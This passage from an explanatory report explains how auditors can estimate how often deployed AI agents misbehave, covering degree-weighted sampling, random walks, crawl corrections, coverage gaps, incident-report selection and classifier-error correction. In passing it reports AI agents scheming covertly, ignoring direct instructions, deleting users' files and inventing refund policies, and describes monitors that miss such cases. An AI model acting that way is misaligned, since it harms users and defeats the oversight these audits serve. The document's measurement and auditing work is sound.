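In the star network of one hub and nine leaves, where only the hub shows the behaviour, neighbour-based sampling reaches the hub 90% of the time and each leaf one time in 90. If the auditor weights by one over degree, the hub contributes 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 and the nine leaves together contribute 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. This lowers the estimate from the raw 90% to 50%, which is still five times the true 10%.

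The correct weight is 1/κᵢ, where κᵢ is the sum of 1/degree across unit i's neighbours. The hub's κ is 9 and each leaf's is 1/9. The hub contributes 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 and the leaves together contribute 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which gives an estimate of 10%.

To calculate κ for an AI agent, the auditor has to know how many agents each of that agent's customers uses, including customers who are not in the sample. A simpler method works if the auditor inspects every agent that each sampled customer has used. *The Weight Sharing Method*, which Favre-Martinoz and Gros wrote for France's national statistics office, explains it with a survey that reaches children through a sample of their parents. Each child's weight is the sum of the weights of its sampled parents, divided by the number of parents the child has in the whole population.

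Suppose an auditor of AI agents samples one in ten of a company's customers, so each sampled customer has a weight of 10. An agent with 50 customers, six of them in the sample, has a weight of 6 × 10 / 50 = 1.2. An agent whose only customer is in the sample has a weight of 10. The estimated totals are unbiased as long as every agent has at least one customer whom the auditor could have sampled. The denominator must count all of the agent's customers in the deployment. If the auditor divided by the six sampled customers instead of all 50, the first agent would also have a weight of 10, and busy agents would be as over-represented as they were before weighting.

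Favre-Martinoz and Gros use the same reasoning to combine overlapping lists. It works on the 12 platforms whose monitors all reported a fault rate of 30% because they had the same eight popular agents. Weighting each popular agent's entry by 1/12 gives the true rate of 3.9%, as merging the lists did. The monitors only need to share the number of platforms each agent is on, not the agents' names.

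Like any other weights, these can produce highly variable estimates when a few units are far larger than the rest, although the estimates remain unbiased. Lavallée warns of this in *Indirect sampling applied to skewed populations* and proposes adjustments that reduce the variance without introducing bias. He tested them on data from Statistics Canada's register of businesses.

### A rate per agent is not a share of agents

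In the thousand-agent audit, the monitor checked the agent behind each conversation it drew, but many monitors read only the conversation. Weighting those conversations by one over the agent's degree is still valid, though it estimates a different quantity.

Let rᵢ be the share of agent i's conversations that show the behaviour. A random conversation belongs to agent i with a probability proportional to kᵢ, and if it does, it shows the behaviour with probability rᵢ. The weight 1/kᵢ cancels the kᵢ, so the weighted estimate is the plain average of the rᵢ over all agents. The share of agents that have ever shown the behaviour can be much higher than this average.

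Suppose each of the 39 faulty agents invents a refund policy in exactly half of its conversations. Then 11.2% of all conversations contain an invented policy, and an unweighted sample of conversations would estimate that percentage. With weights of one over degree, the same sample would estimate the mean rate per agent, 1.95%. Neither calculation gives the share of agents that have ever invented a policy, which is still 3.9%.

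Very different situations can also have the same mean rate. The mean rate per agent is 1% whether 10 agents out of 1,000 misbehave in every conversation or all 1,000 misbehave in one conversation out of every hundred. In the first case the operator has ten agents to repair, while in the second the fault probably lies in something all the agents share.

To estimate the share of agents that have ever misbehaved, the auditor would have to look through each sampled agent's whole history and then apply the weights. Pinterest has a similar problem measuring *user reach*, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item. Dobi and colleagues say that this requires data grouped by user. They suggest sampling users first and then items within each user's views, and leave the details to future work.

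Reading only part of each history introduces a new error that depends on degree. An auditor who reads up to five conversations per agent sees everything an agent with two conversations has done. If an agent with 50 conversations has misbehaved in one of them, the auditor has a 10% chance of finding the misbehavior. Weighting by one over degree doesn't correct this, because the agent is already in the sample and the auditor has recorded it as sound.

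## Estimating the chance of inclusion when no full list exists

An auditor without a full list of agents cannot look up the inclusion probabilities that weighting requires. Often the auditor can only open one agent's records, see which users or agents it is linked to, and move to one of those. The auditor can still work out the probabilities by following a rule for these moves that has predictable long-run behaviour. The usual choice is a *random walk*, in which the auditor repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen user or agent linked to the current one.

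### Why a walk favours well-connected units

Suppose that a network has L links and that, at some step, the chance of finding the walk at each unit is the unit's degree divided by 2L. A unit with ten links passes a tenth of its 10/2L chance, or 1/2L, along each link. A unit with two links passes half of its 2/2L chance along each link, which is also 1/2L. Every link therefore carries 1/2L in each direction, so a unit with k links receives k/2L, the same chance it had before. If the network is connected, meaning that a path joins any two units, this is the only set of chances that stays the same from one step to the next. The walk's share of visits to each unit then settles at k/2L, wherever the walk started.

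A long walk is therefore a form of link-based sampling, and the auditor can correct it by giving every visit, including repeats, the usual weight of one over degree. This method is called a *reweighted random walk*.

A *Metropolis–Hastings walk* corrects for degree bias as it samples. It also picks a random neighbour, but if the neighbour has more links than the current unit, it moves there only with probability (current unit's degree) / (neighbour's degree). Otherwise it stays and counts the current unit again. This makes the chance of stepping from one unit to a given neighbour the same in both directions, so every unit ends up with an equal share of visits and the auditor can take a plain average. In the population of 1,000 agents, a walk at a quiet agent with 2 links would accept a move to a busy agent with 50 links only 4% of the time. If both of the quiet agent's neighbours are this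 busy, the walk counts the quiet agent 25 times on average before leaving, and deleting those repeats would bring the bias back.

*A Walk in Facebook* (Gjoka, Kurant and colleagues, 2009) tested both walks against a uniform sample. Facebook accounts then had 32-bit ID numbers, so the researchers could draw this sample by querying random numbers and keeping the accounts that existed. They tried about 18.5 million numbers and found 1.2 million accounts, of which 984,000 were usable. These users had an average of 94.1 friends. The researchers also ran 28 walks of each kind, of 81,000 steps each. The plain walks gave an average of 338 friends and the Metropolis–Hastings walks gave 95.2. *Towards Unbiased BFS Sampling* (Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran, 2011) reports an average of 93.9 for the plain walks after reweighting.

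The plain walks also reached too many accounts with low ID numbers, even though ID numbers seem unrelated to friendship. Those accounts were older, and their owners had collected more friends.

Reweighting was the more efficient method. In simulations on real networks, Metropolis–Hastings walks had to reach 1.5 to 7 times as many different units to be equally accurate, and on Facebook about three times as many. They spend many of their steps recounting units with few links, so in about 2.3 million steps they reached 957,000 different users, compared with 2.19 million for the plain walks. Gjoka and colleagues still published the Metropolis–Hastings sample, because people who know nothing about weights can use it safely. An auditor who does the analysis in-house would usually be better off reweighting.

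### What stops a walk from working

Tool calls have a direction, so a walk that follows them can get stuck, for example at a search tool that calls nothing. Even if the walk can go on forever, degree no longer gives the right weights. Suppose agent A calls B and C, B calls only C, and C calls only A. A long walk makes 40% of its visits to A, 20% to B and 40% to C. It visits A twice as often as B, although each receives calls from just one agent, and C twice as often as B, although each calls just one agent. If the logs record both the caller and the recipient, the auditor can avoid both problems by moving along calls in either direction and counting both incoming and outgoing calls as links.

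A walk also can't leave the connected part of the network where it starts. In the earlier deployment with 44 isolated pairs of agents, a walk that began in one pair would only ever inspect those two agents. On Facebook, 228,000 of the 1.2 million accounts had no friends, so no walk could have reached them, and Gjoka and colleagues left them out of the uniform sample too. Including them would lower the true average from 94 friends to about 76. The close match between the walks and the uniform sample therefore applies only to users with at least one friend.

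Short walks are unreliable because their results depend on where they start. Gjoka and colleagues discarded the first 6,000 steps of every walk and used two standard tests. One compared the early and late parts of the same walk, and the other compared different walks. How long a walk needs to be depends on what the auditor wants to measure. The number of friends a user has does not depend much on geography, so a walk that stays in one region for a long time can still estimate it well, but its estimate of how many users live in each region can be badly wrong. One Metropolis–Hastings walk overstated the size of Facebook's New York network by roughly 100%. A uniform sample of the same size would have about a 4 in 10 trillion chance of so large an error. But the average over all 28 walks was very accurate.

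A fault that occurs mainly in one company's agents could mislead an auditor in the same way if a single walk spent many steps among those agents or never reached them. Several walks from widely separated starting points would give the auditor a chance to notice the problem.

Conversation logs link users only to agents, so a walk that starts at a user is at an agent after every odd number of steps and at a user after every even number. The walk's long-run share of visits to each unit is still proportional to the unit's degree, so reweighting the whole walk works. But researchers often keep only some of the steps, because consecutive visits tend to resemble each other. Gjoka and colleagues tried keeping every tenth visit, which in a network of users and agents would leave only users or only agents. Stopping many short walks that start at users after the same number of steps would also leave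 only one type.

To study agents, the auditor can keep every visit to an agent and weight it by one divided by the agent's number of users. If the walk picks a random conversation at each step, the weight is instead one divided by the agent's number of conversations.

### A missing gap is not a good sign

Roga (2026) proved in *Friendship paradox disappears under degree biased network sampling* that if the chance of selecting a unit is proportional to its degree, the expected gap between its degree and its neighbours' mean degree is exactly zero. An auditor who uses the friendship paradox as a test, by checking whether the sampled agents have fewer links than their neighbours, therefore cannot conclude from the lack of a gap that the sample is free of degree bias.

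The proof is short. The chance of selecting unit i is kᵢ/2L, and its neighbours' mean degree is the sum of their degrees divided by kᵢ. Multiplying the two cancels kᵢ, so the expected mean degree of the neighbours is

(sum over all units of their neighbours' degrees) / 2L.

Unit i is a neighbour of kᵢ units, so its degree appears kᵢ times when neighbours' degrees are summed over all units, and the total is Σkᵢ². The selected unit and its randomly chosen neighbour have the same expected degree, Σkᵢ²/2L. The neighbour is where a random walk might go next, and once the walk has settled, the expected degree of the unit it visits is the same at every step.

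In the population of 1,000 agents, if the links form at random, a uniform sample has a mean degree of 6.8 and its neighbours have a mean degree of about 37.3. In a link-based sample, both figures are 37.3, so there is no gap even though the sample's fault rate is 22.3% and the population's is 3.9%. Comparing fault rates instead of degrees wouldn't reveal the bias, because by the same argument 22.3% of the neighbours would also be faulty on average.

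A gap near zero also does not show that a walk has run long enough. Roga simulated walks on a random network of 1,000 nodes, the karate club and a Facebook network of 4,039 users. The average gap approached zero in all three, and in the large networks it did so before the walk had explored the whole network. The result holds separately within each connected part, so the gap would approach zero even for a walk stuck in one small part.

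### Crawls that never go back

A *breadth-first crawl* inspects everything linked to the first agent, then everything linked to those agents, and so on. Many auditors would find this more natural than a random walk, and it never inspects the same unit twice. On Facebook, 28 breadth-first crawls gave an average of about 323 friends per user, nearly as far from the true average as the plain random walks were.

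Kurant and colleagues derived the bias for networks whose links form at random, given each unit's degree. Imagine that each end of each link receives a random time between 0 and 1, and that the crawl discovers link ends in order of their times. By time t, the crawl has missed a unit with k links only if all k of its link ends have later times, which has probability (1 − t)ᵏ. So

inclusion probability = 1 − (1 − t)ᵏ.

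When t is small, this is roughly kt, and the crawl has the same bias as a random walk. As the crawl continues, it runs out of hubs and can't count them again, so more and more of the new units it finds have few links. Once it has covered the whole network, every unit has an inclusion probability of 1, so there is no bias to correct.

The correction therefore has to weaken as the crawl covers more of the network. The table applies the formula to the population of 1,000 agents, where the true fault rate is 3.9%. The rates are calculated from the average number of agents of each kind that the crawl would find.

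| Share of agents covered | Busy agent's chance of inclusion | Quiet agent's chance of inclusion | Uncorrected fault rate | Rate after weighting by one over degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 22.1% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 64% | 4.0% | 19.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 44% | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.9% | 1.1% |

Weighting by one over degree works well at 1% coverage but gives an estimate of 1.1% even when the sample includes everyone in the population. Dividing by the inclusion probabilities in the table would give 3.9% in every row.

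To find t, the auditor has to know what share of the network the crawl has covered, which requires knowing the total number of units. In the method of Kurant and colleagues, the analyst guesses t, uses the guess to weight the sample and estimate how common each degree is, and calculates the coverage those estimates imply. The analyst then adjusts t until the implied coverage matches the real one. If a platform publishes its number of active agents, an auditor has the total they need, even if the platform doesn't identify the agents.

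On Facebook, the correction lowered the average across the 28 crawls from 323.9 friends to 85.4, which is 9% below the true 94.1. For a single crawl of 1.19 million users, it lowered the average from 285.9 to 72.7, which is further from the true value. Coverage was below 1% in both cases, so the weights were almost the same as one over degree, and changes in the correction can't explain the errors. Kurant and colleagues think the single crawl happened to start in a sparse part of Facebook. The average number of friends was about 50 at first and rose during the crawl, although in theory it should have fallen. A breadth-first crawl has to cover everything nearby before moving further out, so it can't leave a bad starting point as quickly as a walk can.

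They also tested the correction on nine networks whose true average degrees they knew, using crawls that covered everything within two links of a random starting point. The corrected average was too low in eight of the nine. In a network of web pages, for example, it was 6.1, while the true average was 10.0. An alternative estimator, unbiased for any network, came closer on average but varied so much that its typical error was larger in all nine. For the web pages, its typical error was 55.2, compared with 5.1 for the correction.

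Links in real networks have structure that the random networks in the theory lack. A crawl's early bias is stronger when hubs link mainly to other hubs, because the crawl finds them sooner, and weaker when hubs link mainly to units with few links, as on Moltbook. Gjoka and colleagues warn that the correction will fail in networks made up of large, distinct blocks. An AI deployment could easily be one of these if each company's agents mostly deal with one another. Kurant and colleagues themselves recommend a random walk rather than a breadth-first crawl for estimating the characteristics of individual units.

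### Respondent-driven sampling

Public health researchers have sampled without a list for decades, because nobody has a register of drug injectors or sex workers. In *respondent-driven sampling*, they start with a few members of the group and give each one coupons, usually three, to pass on to other members. Those who come in for an interview get coupons too, and are paid for taking part and for each person they recruit. Participants also report how many members of the group they know, which serves as their degree.

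*Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling* (Volz and Heckathorn, 2008) introduced an estimator that weights each participant by one over the number of contacts they report. The estimator in effect treats recruitment as a random walk. But in real recruitment, one person can recruit three others, nobody can take part twice, and people choose whom to invite. The estimator is still in use. *The Right to Be Counted*, a 2026 study of how far the Canadian census undercounts First Nations and Métis people in Winnipeg, applied it to a survey of 1,090 adults. It also reports checks that the estimates had settled and that the survey had not begun to exhaust the population.

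In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) simulated surveys in which all of the method's theoretical assumptions held exactly. They used 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users, and the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample, according to the review *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)*. At that rate, 500 interviews give about as much precision as 50 to 100 random ones. The usual confidence intervals were also much too narrow. The main problem was variance rather than bias, so the weights were not the cause. Recruits tend to resemble their recruiters, so each new interview adds less information than an independent one would.

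Kurant and colleagues report that Gile and Handcock pointed out that the standard correction is biased when the sample is a large part of the population. As with breadth-first crawls, the bias arises because the estimator assumes that recruitment can return to people it has already reached. Gile later proposed a correction based on the same random-network model that Kurant and colleagues used, but with simulations instead of a formula.

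Researchers can rarely check respondent-driven sampling against the truth, because they use it on populations that nobody has counted. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) tested the method on a population that an existing health study had already recorded, all 2,402 male heads of household in 25 villages in rural Uganda. Starting from ten men, they recruited 927 and compared the results with the records.

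The unweighted sample was fairly representative, although it had too few young men and too few of the wealthiest. Weighting mostly made the estimates worse. Only 31–37% of the weighted estimates were closer to the truth than the raw sample proportions, depending on the estimator and the sample size, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 50–74% of the time. Even when the weights moved an estimate in the right direction, they often moved it more than twice as far as they should have, leaving it further from the truth than before.

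McCreesh and colleagues also calculated weights from a statistical model of which men had been recruited. These weights improved 87% of the estimates from the full sample. Researchers couldn't do this in a normal survey, because the model used records of the whole population. But the result shows that weighting can work in such a sample when the estimated chances of inclusion are accurate, and that the inverse of reported degree was a poor estimate of those chances.

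*Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013), a follow-up study by McCreesh, Copas and colleagues, examined why and found that the number of men a person knew had little effect on his chance of recruitment, unless he knew very few. This may be partly because the survey reached 39% of the population. By a rough calculation using the formula for breadth-first crawls, a man with 20 contacts would have been a little under three times as likely to take part as a man with five, instead of four times. The relationship in the data seems to have been even flatter.

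Inclusion also depended on factors unrelated to the number of contacts. Recruiters rarely offered coupons to young men, probably because villagers did not regard unmarried men as heads of household. Wealthier men were less likely to come in after receiving a coupon, perhaps because the reward was soap, salt or school notebooks worth about a dollar. Among men whom recruiters reported inviting, 85% of the poorest group took part, compared with 69% of the wealthiest. When the researchers also weighted for who took part, the typical error in the estimates of socioeconomic status fell by 38%. The estimates for age hardly changed, because recruiters had mostly not invited young men.

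### When the links come from a log

Some of these problems should disappear in an audit that works from logs. Participants in Uganda seem to have rounded their number of contacts to multiples of five, while a log can record an agent's conversations exactly. A program can choose among links at random, without a bias towards older men, and needs no reward. It can also revisit an agent as often as the theory requires. An auditor with a complete log can skip the walk and sample from a list of all the agents in it. Walks are useful when the auditor can query records but not download them, or has to ask each platform separately.

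The weight should depend on the number of links the walk could have followed, which may differ from the recorded degree. If an agent has 50 users but 30 have refused to let the auditor see their records, the walk can only pass through the other 20, so the agent's degree is 20. Similarly, if the walk covers only March's conversations, the degree is the number of conversations in March, even if the platform displays a lifetime total.

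The network also has to stay the same during the walk. This was a safe assumption for Facebook, where users' numbers of friends changed by only about 1% over five days. But an AI agent may exist for only a single job and disappear before the walk reaches it. Walking through a stored log of a fixed period avoids this problem, as long as the log keeps records of agents that no longer exist.

Knowing the exact degrees would not reduce the variance that Goel and Salganik found, because their simulations already assumed ideal conditions. If neighbouring agents tend to share faults, a walk of 1,000 steps could contain far less information than 1,000 independent draws. The effective sample size calculated from the weights does not account for this loss. The auditor can estimate it by running several separate walks and measuring how much their results differ.

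Some audits follow links using a procedure other than a walk or a complete crawl, for example by inspecting at most five neighbours of each agent and skipping any that are offline. Thompson, in *Simple estimators for network sampling*, proposes a method that could suit these audits. The analyst runs a fast imitation of the sampling procedure many times on the network data already collected, and estimates each unit's inclusion probability from how often it comes up. Logs suit this method because they record the links between sampled agents, but the simulation can follow only links that the auditor has already seen.

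## What reweighting cannot correct

Reweighting changes how much each sampled unit counts. It can't add units that the auditor had no chance of reaching, and it relies on the recorded degrees and labels being right. It also magnifies errors about agents with few links, because those agents get larger weights.

### Units with no chance of inclusion

An agent with no logged conversations has a degree of zero, so a sample of conversations can never include it. Studies of AI use also leave out whole groups of users and products, usually for privacy or technical reasons.

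The main sample in Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT covers only consumer plans, not Business, Enterprise or Education. It excludes people who opted out of sharing their messages for training, gave their age as under 18, or were not logged in, as well as deleted conversations and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions make sense in a study of ordinary use, but an auditor interested in misuse would probably most want to see the banned accounts.

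In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made similar exclusions when they tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took past ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often those replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, Enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. They say their estimates best represent this "filtered slice" of traffic.

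Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. But both sets of rates came from traffic with the same exclusions, so the correlation does not show whether the predictions are accurate for agents that customers run through the API.

How much the missing units could matter depends on *coverage*, the share of the deployment's units that have any chance of inspection. If coverage is c, the prevalence among reachable units is p and the prevalence among the rest is u, then

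overall prevalence = cp + (1 − c)u.

With 70% coverage and a prevalence of 4% among reachable units, the first term is 2.8%. The audit provides no evidence about u, which could be from 0 to 100%, so the overall prevalence is between 2.8% and 32.8%. Inspecting more of the reachable units would make the 4% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 30 percentage points wide. Only information or an assumption about the missing units can narrow it.

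| Assumption about the 30% that the auditor can't reach | Overall prevalence |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% to 32.8% |
| Their rate is at most five times that of reachable units | 2.8% to 8.8% |
| Their rate is between half and twice that of reachable units | 3.4% to 5.2% |
| Their rate is the same | 4.0% |

An auditor who reports 4% for the whole deployment is relying on the last row.

Without assumptions about the unreachable units, the range of possible overall rates for a rare behaviour is nearly useless, even when coverage is excellent. If coverage is 99% and the rate among reachable units is 0.01%, the overall rate could be as high as 1.01%, about 100 times the measured one. Coverage must also be measured in the same unit as prevalence. If the 30% of customers who are out of reach send 60% of the messages, an audit covers 70% of customers but only 40% of messages.

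Williams and colleagues provide some evidence about how far rates measured on one group of users carry over to another. They repeated their predictions with conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. These predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. This gives some support for assuming that rates in other people's chats are within a few multiples of the measured ones. It gives much weaker support for assuming the same about agents that use tools, which Williams and colleagues say would need a separate test.

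A small random sample of the missing units would be better than any of these assumptions. If an auditor checked 100 random units from the unreachable 30% and found the behaviour in four, the 95% confidence interval for their rate would be about 1.6% to 9.8%. The overall prevalence would then be between about 3.3% and 5.7%, ignoring the sampling error in the original 4%. The auditor might not need to read any of the units. Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers so that no researcher saw a user's message, and a company could run classifiers on its enterprise conversations and give the auditor only the counts.

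### When the behaviour affects who gets sampled

People are far more likely to publicise a conversation in which an AI agent deleted their files than one in which it did what they asked. A collection of such reports can prove that a behaviour happens, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and of related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, used words associated with scheming or with shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a second one scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored at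 least 5 described 698 separate incidents.

None of these figures can be turned into a prevalence. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives a share of posts that had already passed a filter for suspicious behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot establish how common the behaviour is across all deployments, and that estimating how prone models are to scheme would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. Since many users don't notice such behaviour, don't post about it or are bound by confidentiality, the researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but they can't tell by how much.

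Shaffer Shane and colleagues are more hopeful about measuring trends. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. But the number of incidents found depends on how much people use AI agents, how often the agents scheme, and how likely a case is to enter the collection. If each of these grew by 70%, the number of incidents would grow by a factor of 4.9. The researchers acknowledge that wider use and changes in reporting could both have contributed to the rise.

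Weighting by degree can't correct for selection that depends on misbehaviour, because two agents with the same number of links have different chances of inclusion if only one of them misbehaves. Suppose users press a "dislike" button in 20% of the sessions in which an agent misbehaves and in 1% of all other sessions. If agents misbehave in 5% of sessions, then 51% of the disliked sessions will contain misbehaviour. An auditor who knew the 20% and 1% figures could calculate the true rate, but measuring them would require a sample that didn't depend on dislikes. Sessions without misbehaviour are almost never reported as incidents, so nearly every case in a collection of incident reports shows misbehaviour, whatever its true rate.

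Complaints also miss some kinds of failure almost entirely. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found failures in 62,557. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and in only 12% was the failure plainly visible from the user's reaction. Many of the conversations had only one user message, which left little opportunity to complain, but even in longer conversations half of the failures were invisible. An auditor can't simply multiply the number of complaints by eight, because the invisible failures are different in kind and include confident wrong answers that the user believed. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violating content at Pinterest was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports.

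Careful curation doesn't solve the problem either. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 publicly disclosed incidents involving AI agents, each with a source and a supporting quotation, and a second person checked every record. They decline to estimate prevalence from these counts because the registry samples public disclosures rather than deployed systems, companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible, and people seldom report the safeguards that worked.

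In the registry, the rate of real harm varies greatly with the route to publication. Real harm occurred in 38% of incidents overall. It occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities. The 38% therefore mostly reflects the mix of the two groups. If a few more prolific security researchers had contributed, the figure would have been lower, even with agents no safer.

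Kumar and colleagues also use best and worst cases where they can't settle a label. For 113 records, it was debatable whether the agent had acted. The share of agent-caused incidents with real harm could be from 27% to 42%, depending on how those records are classified. Like the 2.8% to 32.8% range above, this range reflects missing knowledge, and collecting more records of the same kind would not remove it.

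Complaints can still be a good way to find out what to measure. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of trajectories (records of an agent's steps) that users of coding agents at Meta had disliked. They sorted the problems into three classes: departing from the user's request, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly failing to use tools correctly. They then built classifiers for these problems and ran them on a random sample of 42,920 trajectories from five weeks of use. About 29% had at least one of the problems.

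Nanda and colleagues used the dislikes to decide which problems to look for, but not which trajectories to count. The 29% is therefore an estimate for Meta's coding agents in general, subject to classifier errors. It could still leave out problems that users rarely notice, because they built classifiers only for the kinds of problems that seemed most common.

An auditor who already has a set of suspicious cases can use it if they also inspect some of the other cases, with a known probability. *PinSieve* (2026) describes such a system for checking content quality. Reviewers usually label the items that the system escalates, but only a fraction of those it passes automatically, so *PinSieve* weights each audited item by one divided by its probability of being audited.

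For example, a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, and the auditor reads all 500 and finds misbehaviour in 200. The auditor also reads a random 2% of the 9,500 unflagged conversations, or 190, and finds misbehaviour in three. Each of the three represents 50 conversations, so the estimated total is 200 + 150 = 350, or 3.5%. Pooling everything the auditor read would give 203 out of 690, or 29%. Counting only the cases in flagged conversations would give 2% and leave out the cases the monitor missed, an estimated 43% of the total. With only three cases found in the unflagged sample, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, roughly 2.3% to 6.4%, but the auditor can narrow it by reading more unflagged conversations.

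### When the recorded degree is wrong

A weight of one over degree is only as accurate as the recorded degree. If an agent has k links but the log shows k′, link-based sampling reaches it in proportion to k and the auditor gives it a weight of 1/k′. In effect, it counts as k/k′ agents instead of one, and with a large sample the weighted estimate approaches

Σ(k/k′)x / Σ(k/k′),

where x is 1 for agents that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. If the log understates every degree by the same factor, that factor cancels and does no harm. The estimate goes wrong when the log's errors are larger for some agents than for others and those agents differ in how often they misbehave.

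The table shows what the auditor would estimate, on average, with different mistakes in the log. It uses the earlier population of 1,000 agents, in which busy agents have 50 links and quiet ones have 2. In every case, the monitor correctly judges the agent behind each conversation.

| Mistake in the log | Estimated fault rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9% |
| Every degree is half its true value | 3.9% |
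| Quiet agents' degrees are off by one, equally often up and down | 3.2% |
| Each busy agent appears as five accounts with 10 links each | 11.4% |
| Only the 30 faulty busy agents appear as five accounts each | 14.2% |
| Quiet agents appear in groups of ten, each group under one account | 16.3% |
| Every conversation appears to come from a different agent | 22.3% |

Splitting a busy agent into five accounts multiplies its weight by five, and merging ten quiet agents into one account divides each of their weights by ten. Both errors make busy agents count for too much, which overstates the fault rate here. In the last row, every recorded degree is 1, so the weighted estimate is the same as the raw rate. An auditor would have this problem with API calls that can't be reliably linked into sessions, such as Anthropic's.

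An error of a single link matters much more for agents with few links. If an agent has 2 links but the log shows 1, its weight is twice what it should be, and if the log shows 3, its weight is two-thirds of what it should be. The average of the two is 1.33 times the correct weight, so errors that cancel out in the degrees still make the weights too high on average. The same error in a degree of 50 would hardly change the weight.

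Duplicate identities are common in real data. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of ChatGPT accounts to be somewhat higher than the number of people, because one person can have several logins. They use browser cookies to identify logged-out users in their overall user totals, so someone who clears their cookies or uses two devices in the same week counts twice.

Incident collections also have difficulty identifying which reports describe the same event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged posts with similar wording, then posts about the same product and type of action within 60 days, and then checked 14 viral incidents by hand. This reduced the 895 reports by 22%. They say the final count could be slightly too high or too low, because the method can miss duplicates or merge separate incidents. Kumar and colleagues used shared sources, identifiers and titles to flag possible duplicates,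 and a person reviewed each one, which reduced 602 candidates to 487.

An auditor who can't identify every agent may still be able to bound the error. If every recorded degree is between half and twice the true one, reweighting counts each agent as between half an agent and two agents. The estimated ratio of faulty to sound agents can then be wrong by a factor of at most four. An estimate of 3.9% faulty would be consistent with a true rate from 1.0% to 14%, before allowing for sampling error.

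The auditor could instead report a rate per account. The log usually records an account's conversations exactly, so the weights would be right, but the result would describe accounts rather than agents. If the operator needs a rate per agent, the auditor could ask which other accounts belong to the same agent as each account in the sample. That is less work than resolving identities across the whole deployment, but the answer has to include accounts outside the sample because their links also count towards the agent's degree.

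### When the classifier makes mistakes

Language models now do much of the labelling in audits, and they make mistakes in both directions. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of units with the behaviour that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of units without the behaviour that it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship between the true rate and the flagged rate:

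flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic values. Its classifier, GPT-5.4, had to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a hand-labelled set, it flagged 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If a classifier of AI agents had the same error rates, a correctly weighted audit of the thousand-agent population would flag about 6.5% of agents. The correction gives

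(0.065 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 3.9%,

which is the true rate. Nearly half of the flagged 6.5% are false positives.

This correction is less precise than it looks because the specificity estimate rests on three mistakes in 94 pairs. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. At 1%, the corrected fault rate would be over 6%, and at 9% it would be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity estimate for one film catalogue rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

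False positives are the main danger when the behaviour is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags will be wrong. By comparison, missing one violation in ten lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and corrects it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

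A classifier that flags nothing can't be corrected. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula can't give a positive answer, whatever the sensitivity. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model that judged them noted a suspected bug in 125, but the quality check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of the notes counted as a failure.

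Zhang and colleagues calculate that if such a check flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. They call this range only an order-of-magnitude illustration, because they assumed the specificity, and measured the sensitivity for recurring patterns of defects rather than individual conversations.

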